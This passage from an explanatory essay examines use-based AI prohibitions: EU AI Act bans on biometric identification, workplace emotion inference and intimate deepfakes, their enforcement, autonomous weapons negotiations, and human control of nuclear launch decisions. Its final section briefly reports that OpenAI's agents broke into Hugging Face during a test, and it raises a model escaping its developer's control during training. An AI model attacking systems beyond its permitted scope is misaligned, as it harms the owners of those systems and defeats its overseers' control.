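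This prohibition covers only use by or for the police, so companies can still sell the systems. It also leaves out searches of recorded footage, which come under lighter rules. The Act treats identification after a short delay as live, so that police can't avoid the ban by waiting briefly, but it doesn't define how long a short delay is. A police force that wants to use the exceptions has to install the cameras and software beforehand, which also makes forbidden uses easier.

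### Reading emotions at work

The ban on inferring emotions shows how much depends on wording. The Act's reasons for it are that the technology is unreliable and that workers and students have little power to refuse. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, meaning measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as their face or voice. The Commission's guidelines, which the Future of Privacy Forum analyses in another part of its series, settle some borderline cases and leave others open.

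| System | Prohibited? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| A camera judges whether office staff are angry | Yes | It infers emotion from faces, at work |
| Software judges the same thing from their emails | No | Text is not biometric data |
| A camera notices that a driver is tired | No | Fatigue is a physical state, not an emotion |
| A camera looks for signs of burnout in staff | Probably | The medical exception does not cover general well-being |
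| Software rates applicants' excitement in video interviews | Yes | Hiring counts as part of the workplace |
| A shop camera looks for suspicious customers | No, if it does not track staff | Customers are not at work |
| A camera predicts which employees will resign | Unclear | An intention may not be an emotion |
| A tool that transcribes meetings also reports emotions | Unclear | Inferring emotions is not its main function |

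The ban covers only emotion recognition based on biometric data, so it doesn't apply to an employer who uses AI to infer anger from emails. This is the most awkward case, because the employer has the same power over the worker and may be just as wrong. The limit also gives employers a reason to switch from biometric data to text. The Commission's guidelines treat "attitude" as an emotion, so that a seller can't avoid the ban by renaming the product. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the words mean. The Dutch data protection authority already reads the ban as covering intentions, although its text mentions only emotions.

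### Intimate images

The two newest prohibitions concern child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate images of an identifiable person who has not consented. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, relaying a Politico report, traces the deepfake ban to outrage after Grok, the chatbot on X, briefly let users make sexualised pictures of real people.

Many ordinary image generators could produce such material, so a ban on every system with the ability would have covered harmless products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) therefore states that developers may still build the technical capability. *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a commentary by the law firm William Fry, explains that they may not release a system intended for this purpose. They also may not release one that foreseeably and repeatably produces the material without significant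 technical modification, unless it has adequate safeguards, such as output filters.

This is no longer purely a ban on use, because the developer is now responsible for what others may do with the product. A business that uses such a system breaks the ban only if it intends to make the forbidden material. The Act's duties on users do not apply to individuals using AI for personal purposes, but national criminal law still does.

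The new ban also applies only to images that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. The regulation leaves out partly nude images that show neither, so the ban would probably not cover one of the Grok pictures that caused the outrage, which showed Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini.

### Fines and first results

Under the Act, a company that breaks any of these prohibitions faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A "nudification" business with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face a fine of at most €140,000, which may not deter an owner who expects to close the site and open another.

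National authorities have been able to enforce the eight older bans since August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum found early in 2026 that none had announced any action. This could mean that companies were complying or that authorities weren't looking for violations. At least one of the practices was in use before the Act banned it. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken privacy law by using AI to infer emotions from the voices of its customers and staff, and ordered it to stop.

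There is more evidence that regulators were not ready to look for violations. By December 2026, fifteen months after the deadline, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed regulators under the Act, and appointments in eleven other countries were temporary. According to a German think tank cited by UA.News, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites in the EU were still accessible on the day the new ban took effect, though that is early to judge it. On the same day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services, but under a separate law on online platforms, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. App stores and search engines are few and easy to find, so pressure on them may achieve more than pursuing each site.

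### Weapons that choose their own targets

The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons separately in Geneva since 2014, under the convention that contains the ban on blinding lasers.

Governments have never agreed on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The American Defense Department's definition covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This includes the Phalanx gun, which has defended warships against incoming missiles for decades, when it fires automatically. In 2018 China proposed a much narrower definition, under which the weapon must also be impossible to switch off and able to learn beyond what its makers expect. The Phalanx falls outside this definition because its crew can switch it off and it does not learn. China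 said that year that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons, but under its own definition the ban would have restricted it very little. British doctrine at the time reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that could understand a commander's wider intent, and no such machines existed.

Many governments and campaigners now favour a two-tier approach that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. The campaign Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit those that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a similar position, and has proposed limits on what kinds of target the remaining weapons can attack and how long and how widely they can operate. A Phalanx could stay in service under such rules.

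The approach avoids a fight over one definition, but the line between the tiers also has problems. A weapon that attacks only vehicles also kills the people inside, so an army could attack people and describe its target as a pickup truck. Compliance would be very hard to check, because the same drone can wait for a soldier's approval on one flight and attack without it on the next. Armies also have a growing reason not to require approval, since an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator.

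The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer foresaw much of this difficulty in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021). They argued that the campaign against autonomous weapons had borrowed an unsuitable strategy from earlier campaigns against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. Those campaigns each opposed a recognisable type of weapon, whereas autonomy is a function that an army can add to almost any weapon. Landmines and cluster munitions also had thousands of visible victims, and campaigners could argue convincingly that they struck civilians indiscriminately. The same argument is risky against autonomous weapons, because better sensors might one day make them more accurate than soldiers. Rosert and Sauer preferred to argue that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity, and to require human control instead of banning a category of weapon. The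 campaign's present demand for meaningful control is closer to their advice, although each army would at first interpret "meaningful" for itself.

The convention's review conference ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed one, and about 100 wanted binding rules fairly soon. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, and under the convention's consensus rule any one of its 128 members could have blocked it. Russia's procedural objections also forced several formal meetings to be cancelled that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

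Governments agreed that a group of experts would develop an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The agreement goes further than open-ended discussion, and the experts had already agreed on some elements of a possible text. But the secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026, and a month earlier 163 states had backed negotiations in a committee of the General Assembly. The opponents included countries with some of the most advanced weapons industries, whose consent matters most.

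### A human decision to use nuclear weapons

The United States and China agreed much more quickly on a narrower limit. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This limit is about as simple as "no gas", and the two countries did not have to define AI or list the affected weapons to agree on it.

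The statement also required little change from either country. The United States had already declared in 2022 that it would keep a human involved, and few leaders would want to hand this decision to a machine. The Soviet Union did reportedly consider a fully automatic retaliation system in the 1980s, but it chose one that relied on officers in a bunker. There is no sign that either country canceled anything because of the statement.

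The statement does not provide for verification, and it seems unlikely that either country would let the other inspect its nuclear command system. It also does not stop either country from using AI to interpret radar signals, estimate what the enemy is doing and recommend a response. A president with ten minutes to decide and no other source of information might control the decision in name only. Autonomous weapons are harder to restrict because armies expect to use them every day.

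### Harm without a forbidden use

A rule about uses applies when someone misuses a system, but a model could escape its developer's control during training without anyone misusing it. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and no customer had asked for the attack. The AI Act also generally excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, so a prohibition on letting AI attack computers would probably have applied too late if it had the same exclusion.

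Bans on use do little to deter someone who plans a crime far worse than breaking the ban. Murder with a pathogen is already illegal everywhere, and a law against asking an AI model for help would hardly discourage anyone willing to commit it. Restraint on capabilities is meant to make that help unavailable.

Supporters of use-based rules can reply that most of the harm AI does today comes from what people do with it, and that limits on large models would miss much of it. The developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion reported about 150,000 hours of training on A100 chips for its first version. At a third of peak speed, that comes to about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Neither a compute cap at the EU threshold nor a ban on superintelligence would stop anyone from training a model to undress people in photographs.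 An employer can also monitor workers' faces with a system far smaller than a chatbot.

This is a strong argument for such bans, but it doesn't show that they are enough, because present harm is a poor guide to what more capable systems might do. The EU Act that forbids these uses also places safety duties on developers of models above its compute threshold, regardless of how customers use the models.
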